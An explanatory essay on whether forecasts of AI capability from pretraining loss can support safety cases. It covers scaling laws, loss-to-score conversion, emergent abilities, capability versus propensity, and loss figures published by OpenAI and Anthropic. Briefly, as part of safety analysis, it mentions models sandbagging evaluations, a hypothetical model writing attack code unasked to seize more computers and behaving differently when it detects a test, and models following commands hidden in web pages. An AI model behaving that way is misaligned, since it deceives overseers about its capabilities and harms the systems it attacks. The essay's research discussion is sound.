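# Can forecasts of AI capability from training loss support safety without predicting what models will try to do?

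## Loss, capability, propensity and the safety case

Training loss is the average error that a language model makes in predicting text. Developers can often forecast it before they build a model, and it gives some guide to what the model will be able to do. That is separate from what the model will tend to do, and most worries about AI safety involve both. The distinction began to matter in practice on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use loss to compare their models, to inform shared safety standards and, in time, to pace development. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that he hoped the field would agree on common limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his post in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase. A loss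 limit of this kind is a level of loss that developers agree not to go below until they have met a stated safety condition.

### Loss and the base model

A language model takes a stretch of text as input and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that really follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the right token gets a higher probability next time. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it: a probability of 1/4 costs ln 4, about 1.39, a probability of 1/2 costs about 0.69, and full confidence in the right token costs nothing. Over a text of N tokens, the average is

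loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all the tokens before it)

Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 1.39 means a perplexity of 4, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the log-perplexity, which equals the loss.

Pachocki also describes the process as training a compressor. In information theory, an efficient code can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the token's predicted probability. A token with probability 1/4 takes two bits and one with probability 1/2 takes one, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. He thinks that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence this process produces, and that it is therefore the thing to track.

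A loss figure means little unless we know what text it was measured on. Developers use held-out text, which is kept out of the training data so that the model can't score well from memory. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, explains that OpenAI's figures cover 13 models on one fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. The figures therefore measure how well the models predict one company's code. Comparing them with another company's figures is harder still because, as Mowshowitz points out, different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) give different scores. If one company's tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, its models make fewer and harder predictions on the same file, so their loss per token is higher even if they are equally skilled.

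All of this concerns pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Everything developers do to the model after that is called post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human judgements or on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Finally, they add software that lets the model search the web, keep notes or operate a computer.

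The system released to the public thus differs from the model whose loss the developer measured. The difference matters because Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 gains in ability had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Mowshowitz writes that a measure covering only pretraining is "missing at least half the picture". The fraction is debatable, but pretraining loss by definition excludes these later gains, so every argument that starts from loss has to account for them separately.

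A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used. A loss-based forecast uses loss to predict what a model will be able to do. It may predict a score on one test or on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an example.

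### A theory that leaves the details out

Forecasting from loss is part of a larger attempt to build a physics-style, or macroscopic, theory of neural networks, modelled on the theory of gases. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to track individually, but a short equation gives its pressure from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas. This works because pressure is an average over so many collisions that the differences between individual molecules average out. A macroscopic theory of neural networks would likewise predict a few aggregate quantities, above all loss, without tracking the billions of individual weights.

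Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. Their starting point is that deep learning researchers, unlike scientists in most fields, know the basic ingredients of what they study. People wrote or chose the network's architecture, the training data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights, and researchers can record every weight at every step. They think the obstacle is complexity, because these ingredients interact in ways that nobody can follow in full. Some regularities still appear, and they compare scaling laws to Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws for planets. The comparison is apt for both the strengths and the limits of scaling laws, since Kepler's laws gave good predictions for decades before Newton explained them. Learning mechanics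 is so far a research programme with some good empirical laws, and predicting the scaling laws themselves is still among the open directions that Simon and colleagues list.

They write that a theory of this sort should not try to describe everything, and they prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case. They still expect the theory to help with safety because "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". For the inner workings they look to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the representations and computations inside a trained network, which they hope will complement their theory as biology complements physics. That field starts instead from what the trained network has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that people "specify how models learn, but not what they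 learn".

Whether the missing details matter depends on the task. A boiler inspector needs to know the pressure and the strength of the walls, because if the walls can take the pressure, the boiler holds whatever any one molecule is doing. Anyone basing a safety argument on loss wants a similar quantity, one that developers can measure and forecast, with a level below which the details stop mattering. But a network's details include what it has learned to do with its abilities, and nothing in a gas corresponds to that. A theory of averages is also poorly suited to cases where safety depends on rare events.

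### Capability, propensity and motivation

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it properly, gives it the right tools and directs it at the task. A propensity is how often the model does something in given circumstances, whatever the reason. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts what a model *can do* with what it *tends to do*. A model's motivations are the goals or values that would explain its propensities.

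If a model can, when asked, write a working program that breaks into a server, it has that capability, and one verified success is enough to prove it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since a better prompt, a debugging tool or a little extra training might have brought it out. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a capability elicitation.

Suppose the same model does ordinary programming jobs in which nobody asks for attack code, and it writes some in 1 of 10,000 runs. This rate is a propensity, and it holds only for the circumstances in which it was measured. It might be zero when the job is to tidy a spreadsheet and 1 in 50 when the model needs a password to finish its task. Low rates also take many runs to detect. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester who makes 10,000 independent runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no case, and needs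 about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A service with a million such runs a day would produce about a hundred cases daily.

The claim about motivation would be that the model writes attack code because it pursues some end, such as control of more computers. The count cannot establish this. A rate of 1 in 10,000 fits equally well with a model that misreads an ambiguous instruction, reproduces a pattern from the security tutorials in its training data, or follows a command hidden in a web page. The cause affects how the rate changes in new circumstances. If the model is misreading instructions, clearer ones should bring the rate down. If it is after more computers, the rate may climb when a valuable server comes within reach and drop when there are signs of a test. Motivation matters because a frequency describes the conditions under which it was measured, while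 a correct account of the model's reasons would also apply to new ones, though such an account is a much stronger claim and harder to support.

Capability and propensity can vary separately. A model might be able to write working attack code but never do so unasked, or it might write attack code constantly but never get it to run. Which propensity matters depends on who wants the harm. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the relevant propensity is the model's tendency to refuse, whereas if no human wants the break-in, it is the model's tendency to attempt one on its own.

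*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. In the standard model from psychological testing, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. In one example, the test-taker chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A test-taker that is too cautious or too reckless misses it, even if it can do the sum.

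The researchers then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Propensity and capability together predicted the models' task performance better than either alone. These traits are mild, and the researchers chose easy questions so that ability would not confound the results. The experiment is good evidence that propensity and capability can be measured separately, but it is not evidence that anyone can yet do so for attack code.

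Researchers use "propensity" in broader and narrower senses. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity: an AI is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. By that definition, a model can be misaligned without having goals. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of the coding model CWM, uses a narrower notion of unsafe propensities, limited to tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching. The broader sense is more useful here because a dangerous tendency is just as dangerous when the model was explicitly taught it.

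### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Aviation, nuclear power and the railways have long used them. Whoever wants to run the system bears the burden of proof and must make the argument explicit enough for a critic to find any weak step.

An inability argument is a safety case whose central claim is that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a template for such arguments about cyberattacks, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*. The template says that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe, and that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the level considered dangerous.

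Dangerous-capability evaluations supply most of the evidence. They test whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm, in areas such as hacking, biological weapons or deception. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they mostly use proxy tasks, which stand in for a step towards the harm. The results can understate a model's capability if elicitation was poor or if the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on what a model might do, and says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

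Capability scores need a lot of interpretation, as the assessment of CWM shows. On a test of practical virology knowledge, CWM answered 23.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.0 per cent for human experts and 40.7 per cent for the best of the other models in the comparison. Because CWM did about as well as the experts, its score is poor evidence that it lacks this knowledge. The score better supports the weaker claim that CWM adds little to what other models already offer.

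Capability forecasts can therefore support only the part of a safety case that doesn't depend on what the model tends to do. If no prompt, tool or further training can get working attack code out of a model, its habits and aims make no difference to that particular harm, and a forecast that reliably placed a future model below that level of capability would show this before anyone built it. But a model that can write attack code might never do it unasked, or might do it once in 10,000 runs, or every time a locked server is in its way. To distinguish these cases, a safety case needs evidence about the model's behaviour, and sometimes about the reasons for it.

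## How a loss forecast becomes a forecast of abilities

To help with safety, a forecast has to identify something that a future model will be unable to do. Most attempts to make such a forecast for base models use a scaling law to predict the loss, then a second curve to convert that loss into a score on a particular test. The scaling law is much more reliable than the second curve, but errors that look small in the predicted loss become large in the predicted score.

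### From compute to loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text isn't fully predictable. For example, several words could reasonably follow "she opened the". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

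Hoffmann and colleagues then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the last two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls by 0.12 to about 1.81. That drop is about half of the most that adding parameters and tokens could achieve. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so this second model needs a hundred times the compute.

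Compute alone doesn't settle the loss, since developers can divide it between size and data in different ways. If they spent Chinchilla's compute on a model four times larger and trained it on a quarter of the tokens, the formula would give 1.98. An earlier model called Gopher had four times Chinchilla's parameters and used the same compute. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher got 60.0 per cent right and Chinchilla 67.6 per cent. (There were a few other differences between the two, including the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.)

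The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They traced the errors to a fitting program that had stopped too early and to rounded exponents in the printed paper. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For the two models worked out above, these give losses of 1.97 and 1.89 instead of 1.94 and 1.81. Before rounding, the two versions of the formula differ by 0.04 for Chinchilla, which used at least ten times the compute of any run behind the fits, and by 0.07 at a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

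The practical advice held up better than the loss figures. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended increasing parameters and tokens at about the same rate, and had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Their faulty constants implied a ratio of about 70, but the corrected ones give about 20, in line with the two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains this stability with a derivation showing that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with compute if α and β are nearly equal. A developer can therefore know quite well how to divide a compute budget and still be unsure what loss the model will reach.

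The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the same formula to runs on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. Its constants give a predicted loss of about 2.02 for a model of Chinchilla's size and training. The other figures are for different text, so they don't conflict with this one, but a loss from one corpus has to be converted before it can be used for another.

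Loss forecasts can also become less accurate the further they extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test of the Chinchilla formula, which described the training runs well when researchers fitted it to all of them. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for the remaining runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

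Forecasts can also go wrong when the small models they are based on are poorly tuned. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, settings fixed before training such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models are easier to tune. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore probably explains some reported failures of scaling laws. The team warns that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors even with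 good tuning, and it prefers to use small models for qualitative lessons about design.

### From loss to a test score

A test score can't follow a formula of this kind across the full range of models, because scores have a floor and a ceiling. A weak model does no better than guessing, which earns 25 per cent on questions with four options, and a very strong model gets nearly everything right. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve, which climbs between these two limits.

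Here is an invented one, for a test on which guessing earns nothing:

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp((L − 1.80)/0.02))

The 1.80 is the loss at which the model gets half the answers right, and the 0.02 sets how sharply the score rises around that point. At 1.814, the unrounded Hoffmann forecast for the larger model, the accuracy is 33 per cent. If the true loss is 0.02 higher, the accuracy is 15 per cent, and if it is 0.02 lower, 57 per cent. An error of about 1 per cent in the loss can therefore mean either a poor model or a fairly good one. The two published versions of the scaling law differ by more than three times that error at this point.

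The same error hardly matters on the flat parts of the curve. At a loss of 1.94, the invented curve gives an accuracy of 0.1 per cent, which stays below 0.3 per cent if the loss shifts by 0.02. A forecaster can therefore use an imprecise loss estimate to forecast that a model will lack an ability, provided they know where the steep part begins.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the two-step method on real models in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their targets were two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens respectively. To forecast the targets' performance, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of data for each size. Training the ladder took about 1 per cent of the compute used for the targets. They used a task loss, which measures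 how badly a model predicts the wording of the correct answers to the test questions, instead of loss on general text. They fitted the Hoffmann formula to the task loss, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating task loss to accuracy.

On four tests, including MMLU, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both models. The average error over all eight tests was 4 points, so the errors on the other four averaged at least 6. Errors grew when the loss forecast was turned into an accuracy forecast. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast of task loss for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 7.0 per cent, and the resulting forecast of accuracy was off by 16.9 per cent of the true value.

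The conditions were also fairly favorable. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests because their results were too noisy, and they scored each answer by how well the model predicted its wording, a format in which even small models improve steadily. The more familiar format, where the model picks a letter from A to D, would have left little to measure on the ladder because, as they note, models can't do the test that way at all until they have several billion parameters.

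Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, got similar accuracy from loss on general validation text. They trained 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a 7-billion and a 13-billion model on six tests, to within 5 and 10 per cent of the true scores respectively. The 13-billion model used about ten times the compute of the largest of the 12. They could fit a straight line from loss to score because they first discarded every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) that scored less than 5 points above chance. This is sensible for planning a commercial model, but it means the line only describes models that can already do the task to some extent.

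### When equal losses mean equal abilities

Everything so far assumes that two models with the same loss can do the same things. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the main early evidence for this. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same architecture and tokenizer on one mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave them 12 tests. When they plotted score against loss, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve, so a large model early in its training scored about the same as a smaller model that reached the same loss later in its training. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, you could not tell a model's size from its score on a trivia test.

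The match between loss and ability seems to depend mainly on the pretraining data. In their 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues rely on work by Mayilvahanan and others, which found that the match holds across changes of architecture and even of tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Chen and colleagues explain why the data matters. If a developer adds more code to the training mix, and the model gets better at predicting code but worse at predicting ordinary prose, its average loss may not change even though its abilities do. When they varied the mix, average loss stopped being a good guide to scores, and they had to measure loss separately for each kind of text and train a small neural network to combine the results.

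A conversion between kinds of text is possible in some cases. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets and found that the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another through a simple curve:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ and E₁ are the losses that would remain on each dataset after unlimited training, and K and κ are fitted to the data. The curves still held for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run used to fit them. For models trained on web text with little code, each further improvement in predicting that text reduced their loss on pure code by less.

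The choice of text for measuring loss can even reverse a comparison. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner when scores were plotted against loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to do so when the same models' scores were plotted against loss on programming languages.

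Loss on general text predicts ability rather poorly when the models come from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The rankings agreed poorly with the models' results on hard science, mathematics and programming tests, with an average correlation of 0.36 on a scale where 1 means the same order. These models had been through various kinds of post-training, so the result doesn't refute Du and colleagues, who compared base models trained on the same data, but it does show how much their finding depended on those controls.

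Patel and colleagues got much better results by measuring the models on different text. They ran worked solutions to the test problems, written by strong models, through each of the 18 models and compared the model's predictions at every token with what came next in the solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give the crucial step high probability when shown the steps before it. A weighted combination of 80 such measurements ranked the models with a correlation of 0.81 on tests they had not used to set the weights. In a separate experiment, the method forecast scores across an 18-fold increase in compute during training, with about half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. The measurements are closely related to loss, so the improvement seems to come largely from the choice of text.

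### Why many tests refuse to follow the curve

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from loss partly because of how they are calculated. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's predictions become a multiple-choice score. The calculation starts from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which tends to rise steadily with compute. But the score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probabilities of the particular wrong answers offered, and these change as well.

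Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, so it is marked correct. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05, so it is marked wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is lower (3.22 instead of 3.91). Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities that the model gives to wrong answers.

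Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this weakens forecasts, using five model families and a dozen benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 per cent of the questions showed a strong correlation (above 0.75) between compute and the log-probability of the right answer. After they rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed options counted, the share fell to about 40 per cent, and fell again when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

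Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tests from an earlier scaling study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The setup also mattered. Among ten tests that two research groups had both used, CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one group's results and an irregular one in the other's.

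The 39 per cent figure describes one collection of tests under the research practice of the time, as Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge, and shouldn't be taken as a general law. Some tests may show no trend only because the models in the study cover too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend once the range was wider. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the standard method, which assumes that one average loss is enough to predict every test and that every test follows an S-shaped curve. It proposes instead a neural network that uses the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores.

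The strongest case for optimism is a study from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and fitted a curve directly from compute C to accuracy Q:

−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and used the smaller runs to forecast the results of the larger ones on 12 tests. The average error was about 2 percentage points for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used for the fit. The worst was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that the two-step method does worse because each step adds error. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to predict accuracy directly from model size and data, with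 a different formula, and were off by more than 30 points on average, so leaving out the loss does not always work.

The Apple result is good evidence that average scores on common tests are predictable over moderate extrapolations when one team controls the whole training recipe. There were earlier hints of this. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average results on a set of programming problems in 2023 from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, although larger models didn't always do better on individual problems. But the Apple team, like Chen's, fitted its curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

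### Abilities that appear late

Those discarded runs near chance are often the ones that matter for safety. An ability is called emergent when weaker models show no sign of it and stronger ones have it. Du and colleagues define this in terms of loss. On eight of their 12 tests, scores rose from the start as the loss came down. On the other four, MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to climb. (The figure of 2.2 applies to their corpus and tokenizer and to nothing else.)

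Their 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens each, all stayed close to chance on the four tests. A researcher who had only those models could have forecast scores on the other eight tests rather well, but would have seen flat scores on these four and had no way to tell whether they would rise soon, or at all.

Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that emergence is an illusion created by harsh scoring, and this explains some cases. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each digit rises smoothly from 50 to 90 per cent, its score on whole answers rises from 3 to 59 per cent. A gentler measure would have shown the steady progress. But when Du and colleagues tested the argument on MMLU and C-Eval by measuring the probability of the correct option instead of counting right answers, the threshold was still there. The argument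 also offers limited comfort for safety, because partial success doesn't count in some real tasks, such as breaking into a server.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some data from the flat stretch. If researchers fine-tune a model on a task, meaning that they train it further on examples of that task, the ability appears at a higher loss than it otherwise would, and so in a weaker model. The more examples they use, the earlier it appears. Snell and colleagues described the score with a hinge-shaped curve:

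score = floor + slope × max(T − L, 0)

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" estimates the loss at which a model's score on a task first rises above chance when the model has seen only a few examples in its prompt. The paper fine-tunes copies of weak models on different amounts of data and fits a curve to how that loss changes with the amount of data. It then extends the curve to almost no fine-tuning data to get the estimate.

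On four standard tests, the estimates of T were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases the method worked with models that had used a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. That is a real improvement on having no forecast, but an error of 0.1 could eliminate all of this early warning. By the Hoffmann formula, quadrupling the compute for a model with 3 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens lowers its loss by about 0.1.

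*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities arrive abruptly, at times that depend on the random numbers used to start training. Larger models acquire them more often and earlier. The bottleneck seems to be learning particular attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a network uses to make a prediction. When the researchers copied the right patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, the earlier model gained the ability ahead of time. If this holds generally, a forecast based only on size, data and compute can't be exact for a single run, even in principle, because two runs that match on all three may still differ.

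But a pattern that has to form before an ability appears could also serve as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny networks, identical except for their random starting points, on an artificial language. The ability was induction, which means continuing a sequence by copying what followed the current token when it appeared earlier. Networks learn induction by first forming a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. The appearance of this component predicted when induction would arrive, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15 per cent of the run. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the 30 runs by when induction arrived just as accurately, but it typically came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

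Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tried it on two new setups, where it gave the right interval in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs. He then built a language in which the simpler component is useful on its own and blocked the networks from learning induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A combined rule, which also required early signs in the networks' behaviour, removed the false alarms. This is careful work by a single author on two-layer networks, and it depends on knowing beforehand which component an ability needs. Researchers know this for induction, but nobody has a comparable account of what a network needs before it can plan a cyberattack.

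### Abilities without a curve

Nearly all these results come from tests with hundreds or thousands of short questions that a computer can mark immediately. Dangerous abilities can rarely be tested this way. Breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a pathogen takes a long series of steps, evaluators have few realistic tasks, and judging the result may take an expert. A curve fitted to MMLU doesn't transfer to such work, given that curves often fail to transfer even between ordinary tests. The curve would also describe only the base model, and post-training can shift scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026).

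The harder problem arises when no model has crossed the threshold, because there is then nothing to fit a curve to. If the invented curve describes a dangerous task, a model at a loss of 1.94 succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts, and a tester who makes 500 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of seeing no success. If the curve's midpoint were 1.75 rather than 1.80, that chance would be 96 per cent. The tester is more likely than not to see no success under either curve, so that result does little to tell them apart. But for the next model, at a loss of 1.814, the first curve gives a success rate of 33 per cent and the second gives 4 per cent.

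Raising the number of attempts to about 3,300 would give the tester a 95 per cent chance of at least one success on the first curve. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that used repeated sampling to detect abilities sooner, but they note that it takes an enormous amount of computing power. That work also used tasks a computer can mark. Fine-tuning models as Snell and colleagues did looks more promising for dangerous abilities. It needs perhaps a few hundred worked examples of the task and someone willing to train a model on them. The published evidence for it covers only ordinary tests and a fourfold increase in compute.

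Another proposal is to borrow information from ordinary benchmarks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) is concerned with uplift, the extent to which a model makes people better at causing harm. Measuring it takes experiments with human volunteers, which can last months, while new models arrive much faster. The paper therefore suggests a regression that estimates uplift from public benchmark scores:

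uplift ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + … + βₙ × (score on benchmark n)

Researchers would fit the regression's weights using older models that had been through human trials, and would run new trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a set level. This could save a lot of time for small updates to a model whose effects they already know. It is much less useful for predicting the first model that provides uplift. If none of the older models provided any, every measured value is close to zero, and the regression will predict close to zero for the next model regardless of what that model can do.

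## How loss and ability came apart in frontier models

Most research on loss and test scores has used models far smaller than the ones that worry people. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published losses for their flagship models, which also have scores on a common capability index. The two measures don't move together. For about two years, OpenAI's scores rose steeply while its loss barely changed. In 2026 its loss fell steeply, but its scores didn't start rising correspondingly faster.

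### What the two companies measured

Pachocki's figures, released on 22 November 2026, cover models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model from that month. The test text is OpenAI's own private code, so the models can't have learned it from the web. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, records an internal joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

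GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Then came a long flat stretch. Mowshowitz points out on Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better at pretraining's own task, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The latest figures, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), are 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased model. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token about 37 per cent, GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47 per cent. (These are geometric means, which is what a loss converts to.)

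Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 凤凰网, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best internal model, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.225.

The Japanese site oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) that each company measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. The difference in loss therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's model is three times better at prediction than OpenAI's. Anthropic's code may be more repetitive, and the tokenizers may differ too. Comparing the slopes also requires care, because a fall of 0.01 on one body of text can correspond to a larger or smaller fall on another. It is safest to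 compare when each curve gets steeper.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

The capability scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI publishes the ECI and fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table lists both indices next to the losses. The losses and AECI scores are from Kaplan's charts, as 凤凰网 and oaoage report them, and the ECI scores are Epoch's figures from September 2026.

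| Model | Base-model loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the usual name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Compare losses only within one company.)

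GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than all three but scores 12 points lower than o3. Ranked by loss, GPT-4.5 would be first of the four models, but it came third on the AECI.

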